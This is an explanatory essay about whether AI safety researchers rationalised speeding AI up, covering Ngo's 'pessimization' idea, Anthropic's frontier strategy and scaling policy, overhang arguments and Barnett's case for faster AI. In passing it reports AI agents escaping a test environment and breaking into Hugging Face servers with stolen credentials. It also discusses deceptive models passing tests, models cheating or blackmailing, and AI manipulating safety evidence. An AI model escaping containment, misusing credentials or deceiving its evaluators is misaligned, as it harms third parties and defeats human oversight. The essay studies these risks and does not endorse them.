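Ngo's example from OpenAI is WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for seeing it as an alignment project, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied to Ngo's post, saying they had argued with everyone involved at the time because the honesty argument was obviously bad. So the objection was raised at the time, though the people working on WebGPT may still have sincerely believed the argument.

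Ngo thinks many people choose the convenient story because they "really want to pull some lever that feels important". They may need to feel they are affecting the world, or fear wasting their potential. Big levers also tend to come with money, prestige and powerful friends, which Ngo says were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague kept its ideas for better language models to itself, thinks rewards change what people believe as well as what they do. In his account, people's beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and hardly anybody decides to help kill everyone for money. Intelligence doesn't prevent this shift, because clever people produce better justifications.

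Money can't be the whole explanation. As Ngo understands it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also talked itself into trying to build AGI, and it could offer far less money or prestige than a frontier lab. The wish to have a large influence might explain that too. A simpler possibility is that planning for a technology nobody has built is hard and most people are bad at it.

### Why colleagues did not object

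A community can correct its members' self-serving arguments if somebody is willing to point them out. Ngo thinks AI safety researchers were rarely willing to do so. Many of them belonged to the rationalist movement, an online community interested in clear thinking, where people normally assumed good faith and treated disagreements as honest mistakes. They were also afraid of criticising powerful people in public. As a result, he says, they gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years.

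While writing his retrospective, Ngo returned to one of the few early posts about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would be good for safety, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo took this at face value. He then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power that was supposed to be the danger.

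Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying, which is a different charge from self-deception. He places people on a spectrum from fully sincere to fully scheming, with sycophants in between, and puts his past self among the sycophants. He had shied away from the question of Altman's honesty rather than weighing it up and deciding in Altman's favour.

Some of the silence came from company guidance, which an employee may follow while seeing the danger perfectly well. A person who worked on DeepMind's communications and policy staff from 2018 recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism, then steer the conversation towards health or climate. Changing this guidance took months of internal advocacy.

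### Pessimization and the slippery slope

Ngo calls the overall pattern pessimization, the tendency of a person or group to produce the opposite of their stated goals. The word is modelled on optimization, which doesn't require reaching a perfect result. Similarly, a movement can pessimize without bringing about the worst possible outcome, as long as it keeps pushing in the wrong direction.

One way to do this is what Ngo calls "jumping down the slippery slope". A person decides that an outcome is inevitable, concludes that contributing to it does little harm, and so becomes one of the main forces bringing it about. His central example is a 2015 email to Musk in which Altman dismissed the possibility of stopping AI and went straight on to who should build it. One reader objected that Altman may simply have seen a chance to gain power, in which case he made no mistake.

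ChatGPT is a clearer case of what Ngo has in mind. He doesn't remember how the team justified the launch, but expects they thought somebody else would release a similar product if they didn't. The most likely candidates were Anthropic and DeepMind, where researchers concerned about alignment were also building chatbots. If each group takes the others' progress as given, each can feel that its own contribution is small, even though together they make up most of the race.

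Ngo is unsure whether acceleration has been bad for the world because he distrusts his own large-scale reasoning about consequences. But he is confident that great power should not go to people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, or to communities that fail to hold them to account. If acceleration turns out well, these people will have done good by accident, and their later actions may have worse results.

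Lukas and Tom, two commenters on Ngo's post, argued about the sense in which people had produced the opposite of their goals if acceleration might have been good. To illustrate their disagreement with invented numbers, suppose that people have 15 units of knowledge about alignment when AI reaches a certain level of ability. They would have had 10 if the AI safety community had never existed, and 30 if everybody in it had refused to work on capabilities.

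Lukas would not call this pessimization, because 15 is more than 10. The community fell short of 30 because some of its members were pursuing something else, such as putting careful people in charge of AI. He compared Ngo's charge to accusing effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, of harming animals because some of them work on other causes. Tom agreed that the community had probably not made alignment worse than it would otherwise have been. But he thinks people should lose credibility if they promise to advance alignment, mostly advance capabilities, and then start saying that the real benefit is having the right people in power.

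By Lukas's definition, the charge fits particular groups better than the whole community. He found it plausible that Anthropic's founders would have said they were advancing alignment more than capabilities, and that they have so far advanced capabilities more.

### Warnings that recruit builders

Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer on industrial economics, puts more weight on what worried people said than on how they reasoned. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who spread the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful inspire others to build it. To convince an audience that AI could end the world, a speaker must first convince them that it could do astonishing things. Ambitious listeners may believe in AI's power but not its danger, or believe in both and decide to build it first.

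His evidence is mostly about who met whom. Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor, and met one of DeepMind's founders at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the same cause, also invested early in DeepMind. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder close to effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruists invited leaders of the labs to speak and recruit at their conferences.

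Landau-Taylor says the result was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why a campaign to raise awareness would help when it could inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the objection and thought it entirely plausible that they would make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one man's memory of a conversation 12 years earlier, but the worry was around at the time, since Shane Legg had voiced a version of it in 2011.

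The connections show that the warnings brought money and people together, but not that the warnings changed anyone's mind about building AI. Legg and Hassabis had their own reasons for wanting to build it. The mechanism fits OpenAI better, because its founders cited the danger as a reason for starting it.

It also doesn't require self-deception, since those who gave the warnings and those who acted on them may all have said exactly what they thought. The underlying weakness Landau-Taylor describes is close to the politician's syllogism. He says the movement's members disagree about what to do but are united by the belief that "Something Must Be Done", so they back half-baked programmes that relieve their anxiety. He expects lobbying governments to have the same result. If the American government becomes convinced that AI is important, he thinks it will fund AI development, most likely through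 the military.

### Ordinary failure

*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* (2025) objects that pessimization explains nothing that plainer ideas don't. Activists sometimes lose. Early AI safety advocates warned that companies would be reckless, and some people ignored them and founded reckless companies. Outsiders may then see the advocates as part of the cause because they were there when it happened. The advocates may also have blundered by underestimating how many people would hear that AI was huge but miss that it was a huge threat. Landau-Taylor describes the same misunderstanding, but the post treats it as a communication error that any movement could make. Opportunists also attach themselves to popular causes, and some businessmen used AI safety to raise money.

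The post applies these explanations to other movements too. Suppose environmentalists want to stop an oil refinery on a wetland. They could ally with people who worry about carbon emissions, people who love the countryside and neighbours who hate noise, and they may need all three groups to win. But the alliance will have strengthened the countryside lovers, who may later oppose a solar farm. If the environmentalists turn them away, the refinery may go ahead. Either way, a critic can later point to the harm and call the environmentalists' choice self-defeating.

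The writer thinks we should compare a movement with a realistic replacement, not with an imaginary version that makes no mistakes. By this standard, the Bolsheviks were probably worse than the average revolution that might have replaced them. AI safety did well, because the likely alternative was a community of optimistic futurists who would hardly have noticed the risks. This is a fair way to judge whether a movement was worth having, but we can't learn much from it about whether the members reasoned honestly, because a movement can be better than its replacement and still be full of people who fool themselves.

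The writer also worries that anyone who tries something difficult and fails will be accused of pessimizing, often by people who never tried. The writer criticises Ngo for using the concept to defend a claim about Western elites and Hamas. Ngo replied that he should have phrased the claim more carefully but still thought its core was right.

Ngo accepted much of the general criticism. He noticed that he had made the same objection to "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the force behind failures of coordination, because the concept compares the real world to one with perfect coordination. He agreed that fear of pessimizing is a poor guide to action and could end with everyone accusing everyone else. He would rather people tried to be virtuous. He said he hopes to describe the mechanisms of pessimization precisely, and that if he can't, this should count significantly against the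 concept. The post's writer then conceded that small mistakes do unusual damage when a movement has many adversaries, and that this effect might deserve a name.

A comment on the post points to a real difference between the two views. Some errors in reasoning add noise to people's beliefs, while others push beliefs in a particular direction. If ten people make ordinary mistakes about whether to speed AI up, and each is equally likely to err either way, the chance that all ten err towards speed is about 1 in 1,000. A lopsided record therefore looks like evidence of bias. (The commenter thought such biases are rarely stronger than the pull of the truth, and that most movements that backfire were unlucky.)

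However, even unbiased people can leave a record in which most of the visible mistakes favor speeding up. Those who wrongly decided that speeding up was safe went to work at the labs, where everyone could see the results, while those who wrongly decided it was dangerous stayed away and left little evidence of their mistake. Competition may add to the effect, because if ambitious people rise to the top of a field, its leaders can be self-serving even when most of its members are not.

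### If alignment was simply harder

The baseline hypothesis, that capabilities were easier to advance, is a problem for Ngo's explanation because it accounts for the same history without assuming that anyone was biased, or perhaps even mistaken.

In reply to a similar point from Lukas, Ngo wrote that people whose strategy has mostly driven capabilities ought to find a better one "or else to go sit on a beach somewhere". Doing nothing is the option that the politician's syllogism leaves out. If every available project does more harm than good, the difficulty of finding a better one doesn't justify choosing any of them. Lukas answered that the field's good work outweighs the harm by a good margin, so stopping would be a loss. By then they were disagreeing about the size of the benefits and harms, which Ngo had hoped to avoid.

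Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check), pressed Ngo on the same point. He recognised himself in Ngo's account of Paul Christiano's career and said he would have made the same choices. Marks wrote that he should change what he does if those choices had made things worse, but he wanted a more careful analysis of the good they had done. Ngo said this would require estimating what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can do reliably. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck.

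Instead he offered a comparison with the years before the First World War, when each government had sensible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks suggested that some safety researchers are more like medics, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that their army will also fight better. Ngo liked the engineer comparison. He imagined a peace movement in 1905 whose leaders work on weapons targeting so successfully that they set off a wave of investment in arms. Eventually nobody can tell the movement's sincere members from those who rationalise or lie, and it can no longer act as a movement.

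The comparison explains why Ngo cares more about honesty than about the balance of good and harm, but it doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. Another commenter argued that disagreement would explain most of what Ngo describes. Someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of the work on alignment will mind faster progress much less than someone who expects people to do it, and neither has to be fooling themselves.

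### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Much of the history fits both explanations equally well. Work at a frontier lab was both easier and better rewarded than solving alignment, so we can't tell which of these led people to choose it. Lukas named two things that would show rationalisation. One is an accounting in which a project's costs so clearly outweigh its benefits that no clear-eyed person could have approved it, which Ngo admits he can't supply. The other is a set of arguments so weak, or so inconsistent over time, that bias explains them better than an honest attempt to get the answer right.

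Ngo therefore looks at what people do when their stated reasons fail. An honest person whose reason for joining a lab later collapsed should sometimes say so in public, while a self-deceiver will tend to find a new reason for the same job. Silence is only weak evidence of self-deception, though, because most people never write a retrospective. Suppose that honest people publicly revise their views 40% of the time and self-deceivers 10%. If we start with a 50% probability that someone is self-deceived, their silence raises it only to 60%, but a public revision lowers it to 20%.

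Christiano did write a retrospective on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. He argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. But he had co-written a paper on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, in which raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. Ngo finds it suspicious that Christiano didn't discuss this result. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the small model had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters. Ngo accepted that this could shrink the gap a great deal, but he still thinks Christiano should have addressed the result. Lukas was not convinced that the omission showed rationalisation.

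Christiano also left OpenAI for a small organisation that works on alignment theory, which is an odd choice for someone drawn to large-scale influence. Ngo replied that after a few years at a famous company, there is less to gain from staying. That may be so, but if staying at a lab counts as evidence of self-interest and leaving doesn't count against it, the test can only point to self-interest. Ngo also wants people to treat hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise have happened as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown integrity. This might make sense as a safeguard, but it assumes the answer to the question the evidence is supposed to settle.

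Some people have revised their views in public. Marks wrote that the old arguments for using up easy improvements early now look bad or half-baked. He volunteered that he publishes less of his work than he used to, which he called "maybe a bad sign". The researcher who had objected to WebGPT no longer believes in the reasoning behind their own project at the time, which studied what goes wrong when a model is optimized too hard for an imperfect measure of success.

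Ngo changed his mind twice in the same discussion. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which described how language models improve as they grow. Readers told him that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, which he had inferred from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a severe critic of the labs, had praised an early RLHF paper for measuring where the method failed. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

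Anthropic could have been the best test of the self-deception explanation. According to Ngo, Amodei intended the company not to push capabilities forward, and when it began to do so, no employee publicly resigned over the change. But Amodei had never discussed this intention in public, so outsiders can't compare what the company did with the reasons he would have given.

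## The case for working at the frontier in order to make it safer

Anthropic now publicly explains why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. Before it sold shares in 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company calls its decision to go ahead "a calculated bet" in another statement, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who don't.

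Like Altman's 2015 email to Musk, the case for working at the frontier is a comparison of two options rather than the bare syllogism. Whether joining the race is the better option depends on quantities nobody knows. Suppose a reckless lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds AGI first, and a careful lab has a 10% chance. If a careful lab joins the race and has a one in three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to about 16.7%. But an extra competitor may make everybody hurry. If the hurry adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is about 21.7%, and the careful lab should have stayed out. Joining lowers the overall risk only if the hurry adds less than about 3.3 points.

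Even if somebody is certain to build AGI, the date and the number of competitors may still depend on who takes part. So the claim that AI is coming regardless isn't enough to justify working at the frontier.

One reader of *What just happened?* defended the bet by imagining that 15 years ago, everyone worried about AI had given up any work that might speed it up. Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have had AI researchers, and progress would have continued more slowly. At the critical moment, no head of a leading lab would be on record as saying that AI could kill everyone. Safety advocates would go to the Senate as complete outsiders, and the labs would campaign against them. The reader also asked why a lab would listen to people who had developed a theory of alignment without ever working with a modern system.

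Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. He complains, though, that Amodei, by racing on OpenAI's behalf, did much to create the competitor that Anthropic now says it has to keep up with. This is a good reason to distrust the strategy's record, but it doesn't settle what a careful developer should do now, since OpenAI will exist whatever Anthropic decides.

### Safety research on the strongest models

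Some failures can't occur in weak systems. For example, researchers can't practise catching a model that hides its plans if they only have models that can't plan. Amodei made a version of this argument at OpenAI in 2019, when he told Karen Hao that the company wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. Geoffrey Irving recalled that his team had struggled to make language models follow instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger.

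Anthropic's first paper made the point more generally, arguing that if researchers can try to address a problem directly, "then one needs a good excuse for not doing ...". Alignment researchers used to have an excuse, because there were no general-purpose, highly capable AI systems to study, but they lost it once large language models were developed.

Marks, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, argues that safety researchers need to test simple methods, even ones they don't expect to be enough. One proposal for supervising advanced AI is debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. If debate seemed to produce honest models, researchers could find out whether the debating had helped only by testing whether ordinary human ratings worked as well. Marks also thinks safety researchers should have some experience with the systems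 that companies sell, because otherwise they may miss mundane improvements, such as training tasks that are harder for a model to cheat on.

Ngo replies that for Anthropic's first paper, the researchers built an assistant so they would have one to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. Hobbhahn and Räuker say that building stronger models just to test safety techniques is like gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

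Safety researchers need access to strong models, but they don't necessarily have to be the first to build them. EleutherAI, a group that set out to release an open model similar to GPT-3, argued that safety researchers needed such models to work on. It also estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, because everyone then knew that such a model was possible. If that is right, a lab does most of the harm by being first, and one that stays slightly behind could do much of the same safety research with less harm. But the most worrying behaviour may appear first in the leading model, which outsiders can study only if its owner lets them.

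Marks thinks that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best career option for someone who wants to improve the world. He recommends working on the labs' safety teams or at outside organisations such as Redwood Research, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Standards that other companies copy

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes its hope of starting a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards.

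Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, also describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

The policy also changed what Anthropic's own staff did. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the example of defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many departments. Engineers had to make the classifiers efficient enough to run all the time, other staff had to deal with customers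 whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partner companies that offered Claude had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like the policy, though he isn't sure these particular risks deserved so much effort.

Karnofsky works at Anthropic and so has an interest in saying this, but his account of how a written rule can get busy people to cooperate is believable. It is less clear how much being at the frontier contributed. He developed and pitched the idea of such policies with METR, which has never been a frontier lab. A frontier lab could add a demonstration, since competitors can less easily dismiss a safeguard that runs on a leading commercial product than one that has only worked on a weak model with few users.

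A lab with a large enough lead could do more than set an example. Hobbhahn and Räuker imagine careful developers who control the best technology and give other companies access only if they behave safely. The other companies will ignore the offer if they can get something nearly as good elsewhere, so the lab would have to move fast to get far enough ahead.

### Using each generation to make the next one safe

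Marks doesn't think anyone has to solve alignment for all future systems at once. In his plan, developers build a series of AI systems, AI-1, AI-2 and so on, and use what they learn from each one, along with its help, to make the next one safe. For every system AI-*N*, two things must be true:

1. AI-*N* does not take over.
2. AI-*N* is useful enough for safety work that both conditions will also hold for AI-(*N*+1). It must be good at the work, and it must not sabotage it.

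The first condition is easiest to meet at the start, because weak systems can't take over. Later it will depend on what people have done by then, including how well they have protected the world's computers against attack and whether they have built systems inclined to take over. The safety work will change too, and Marks expects much of it to consist of tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating an incident and reporting on it accurately.

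If the plan can work at all, small improvements matter a lot. With ten generations and a 95% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all ten is about 60%. Raising the chance for each generation to 97% raises the overall chance to about 74%. This is the best argument for unglamorous safety work at a frontier lab, since a slightly more honest model this year may help researchers make a better one next year.

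Marks thinks the situation could be much worse. Today's systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in language people can read. They are also useful for some tasks that are hard to check. Developers might instead have ended up with systems that were very good at making money but no help in investigating AI.

Ngo objects that the developers can't tell how close they are to a takeover. They can go on believing that the plan is working until it fails, which he thinks is roughly what all the AGI companies are doing. Tests are of limited help, because a deceptive system has a reason to pass them. If a lab starts with a 10% suspicion that its new model is deceptive, and a deceptive model would pass the tests 80% of the time while an honest one would always pass, then a pass only lowers the suspicion to about 8%. If the lab wrongly trusts the model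 and lets it help train and test its successor, the error may carry over into every later generation.

Anthropic has faced a milder form of this problem with biological weapons, a risk that doesn't depend on models deceiving anyone. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If developers can't agree on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold in biology, they will find it even harder to agree on whether one is secretly working against them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may have manipulated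 much of the key evidence.

Ngo suggests a different test: whether a system gains more power for itself than people gain by using it. He compares the developers to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only while the Indians remained divided. Copies of one AI model might act together much more easily, especially if the developers have given them all the same strong character. Ngo guesses that Anthropic has no compelling reason to believe that Claude hasn't already subverted parts of the company's computing infrastructure. He offers no evidence that it has, and admits that it's difficult to say what counts as control, so his test wouldn't give a clear signal either. But his objection doesn't depend on having a better test, because a plan that goes ahead until something looks wrong needs a reliable way of noticing, and Marks doesn't name one.

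The plan is also hard to separate from a plan to go faster. A model that is good at alignment research will usually also be good at research into making AI more capable. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If this works, the time between model generations would shrink just as the checks became more important.

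### Speeding up early to avoid an overhang

Christiano argues that speeding up AI early is itself a safety measure, because it uses up easy improvements while AI systems are still weak and mistakes are survivable. These easy improvements build up as an "overhang" when people neglect one ingredient of AI progress, such as chips, algorithms or money, while the others grow.

Spending is the clearest example. If labs already spend $1 billion on a training run, the next tenfold increase may require new chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. But if they have stopped at $10 million, a company that discovers how well larger models work could increase its spending a hundredfold almost at once, using existing chips made for other purposes.

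Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed overhangs as early as 2008, with hardware as the limiting resource. The idea was a background consideration then, and people only later used it as a reason to hurry. Christiano applied it to language model agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He wrote that if agents were weak merely because few people had tried to improve them, the neglect was creating "dry tinder". On this view, Kulveit's group in Prague may have made the problem worse by keeping its ideas about agents to itself.

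*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, a LessWrong post, makes a related argument about public attention. It praises the image generator Stable Diffusion for making people take deepfakes seriously while posing little danger itself. The post compares AI to a heavy pendulum between two buttons, one that wins a prize and one that ends the game. The player can't lift the pendulum to the good button and has to swing it, which means letting it travel part of the way towards the bad one. A commenter replied that this would be an ideal strategy if we knew exactly where the bad button was and could all stop just before reaching it. We don't know where it is or whether we could all stop in time, for the reasons Ngo gives against the generation-by-generation plan.

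Ngo's complaint about a "bottleneck of the gaps" applies even when each use of the overhang argument is reasonable on its own. Someone who wants to speed up algorithms can argue that chips will still limit progress, while someone who wants to speed up chip production can argue that algorithms will. Each argument may be sound if the other person fails, but if both succeed, neither limit remains. Chips may not stay scarce. Ngo quotes a finding that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas.

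The argument is even weaker if AI can improve itself quickly through software alone. The chips that companies had already bought to use up one overhang would have created another, because they could be used to run more AI researchers. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that safety researchers who take the possibility seriously can't also defend past acceleration by saying that hardware would hold AI back.

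Marks accepts the objection and does not base his own case on overhangs. Another reader, who once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now doubts that delaying the boom in language models by four years would have made later progress much faster, even though chips would have improved in the meantime. Particular overhangs may still exist, but anyone who wants to speed something up for this reason has to explain which ingredient will stay scarce and why nobody else will soon make it plentiful.

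### What insiders have been able to change

The last argument for taking part is that worried people inside a lab can influence the lab and, through it, governments. Marks, one such insider, calls the case for joining a lab as a form of political leverage "currently weak". He expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of their research, because a company can ignore staff it no longer needs. Anthropic also already has many employees who care about safety, so one more adds little. In his experience, its leaders respond to good arguments, and better evidence would achieve more than extra pressure. If the leaders have fooled him about this, he says, they would probably fool a new recruit too.

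Ngo is more negative about his time at OpenAI. He thinks almost all the good he and Daniel Kokotajlo did there came from learning to deal with people working against them. Neither had planned on this, and Ngo believes most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at it.

#### Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

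Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. So someone who joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy did have influence, and he used some of it to remove a promise he thought would backfire. He expected the old rules would soon require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, and he did not think other companies would follow if Anthropic paused alone.

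A critic could see this as the pattern Kulveit describes, in which people's beliefs shift to suit their employer. But the reason Karnofsky gave in 2026 was already in METR's original 2023 proposal, which said that a company might carry on if its rivals did. The proposal also said that such a company should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that language was too strong, because there may be a long period when nobody can show whether the danger is low or high.

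Anthropic's current policy still includes promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

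Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic's bet assumes. If two careless labs both adopted the second promise, neither would have to stop until the other became careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its managers, who will then be under great pressure.

Anthropic still promises to protect employees who report breaches of the policy and not to use contracts that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Outside experts must review its risk reports in some circumstances, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to approve the reviewers. Until July, Anthropic promised to show the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it now promises only to show them to at least 200 employees. Mowshowitz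 notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Other companies can copy a retreat as easily as they copied the original policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its word. The policy helped to shape some laws, but in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction with the US federal government.

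#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the three had done.

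The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter the three published, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

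Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and researchers can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. OpenAI had also invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report in late August, so the company was not refusing all scrutiny. But the case shows how much insiders depend on their employer's permission. Safety staff are most useful to the public when they can tell outside evaluators what they know, and the company decides which of those conversations break its rules. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, safety staff at OpenAI will have lost some of their influence, even if the company had good reason to fire the three.

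## The view that faster AI is good, and that caution can commit the same fallacy

Anthropic's defenders and critics mostly agree that speeding AI up is a downside, but disagree about whether safety work at the frontier makes up for it. Matthew Barnett thinks speeding AI up is a benefit. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and he expects faster AI to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. If he is right, the founders of the three companies may have done good even if they reasoned badly.

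### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett thinks nobody can know what faster AI will do over billions of years, since experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty. He would judge faster AI as we judge most policies, by its effects on people alive today.

This puts Barnett at odds with Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that the future could contain more than 10^23 lives if humanity survives and spreads through space. On that view, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction outweighs billions of lives saved by faster progress. Barnett replies that an asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth for good, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably carry on and might build a civilisation. The certain loss would be the eight billion people now alive. He calls that an absolute disaster, but says we must weigh it against the people AI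 could save. An AI capable enough to kill everyone would also be capable enough to cure diseases that are incurable today.

Barnett accepts that safety sometimes justifies delay. He would take a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. About 62 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The one-year delay would therefore prevent 800 million expected deaths, while 62 million people would die during it. The ten-year delay would prevent 80 million, while 620 million would die. A one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.8 points. This calculation assumes that AI would have saved everyone who died during the delay, which favors faster development.

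So Barnett's conclusion rests on the factual beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce that risk. He points to planes, lifts and anaesthetics, which became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. That is a reason to keep releasing AI systems, but it doesn't show that they should improve faster than they do now, because if people learn to live with a technology by using it, they need some time with each version.

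One compromise would be to speed up narrow medical tools and slow down general-purpose AI. Barnett doubts this would work, because medicine needs far more than discoveries. Extra spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which depend on other industries, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks only AI systems that can do most kinds of work would speed up both medical research and the industries it depends on, and that what makes these systems useful also makes them risky.

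### The dispute over evidence

Barnett explains why he thinks the risk is low in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay he wrote with two colleagues at Mechanize. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone while pursuing them.

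Barnett and his colleagues object that this theory makes no predictions anyone can test on today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's cheating or blackmail as a sign of alien drives, though both are familiar human vices. When a model behaves well, they say it was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies means to poison everyone.

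The essay also rejects the book's analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genome, which contains none of what the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so the result should match the training much more closely. Barnett and his colleagues also don't accept that developers will get only one try. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which the systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and people could still find and correct mistakes.

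These are good objections to the claim that doom is nearly certain, but they are less effective against a moderate risk. If the chance of extinction is 5% and a year's delay would cut it by a fifth, the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is more than the 0.8 needed. It isn't very comforting that AI systems have human vices, either, because a selfish human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, as one commenter on the essay pointed out. Barnett and his colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. Eight months after they published the essay, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which adds to the list of plausible risks by their own standard.

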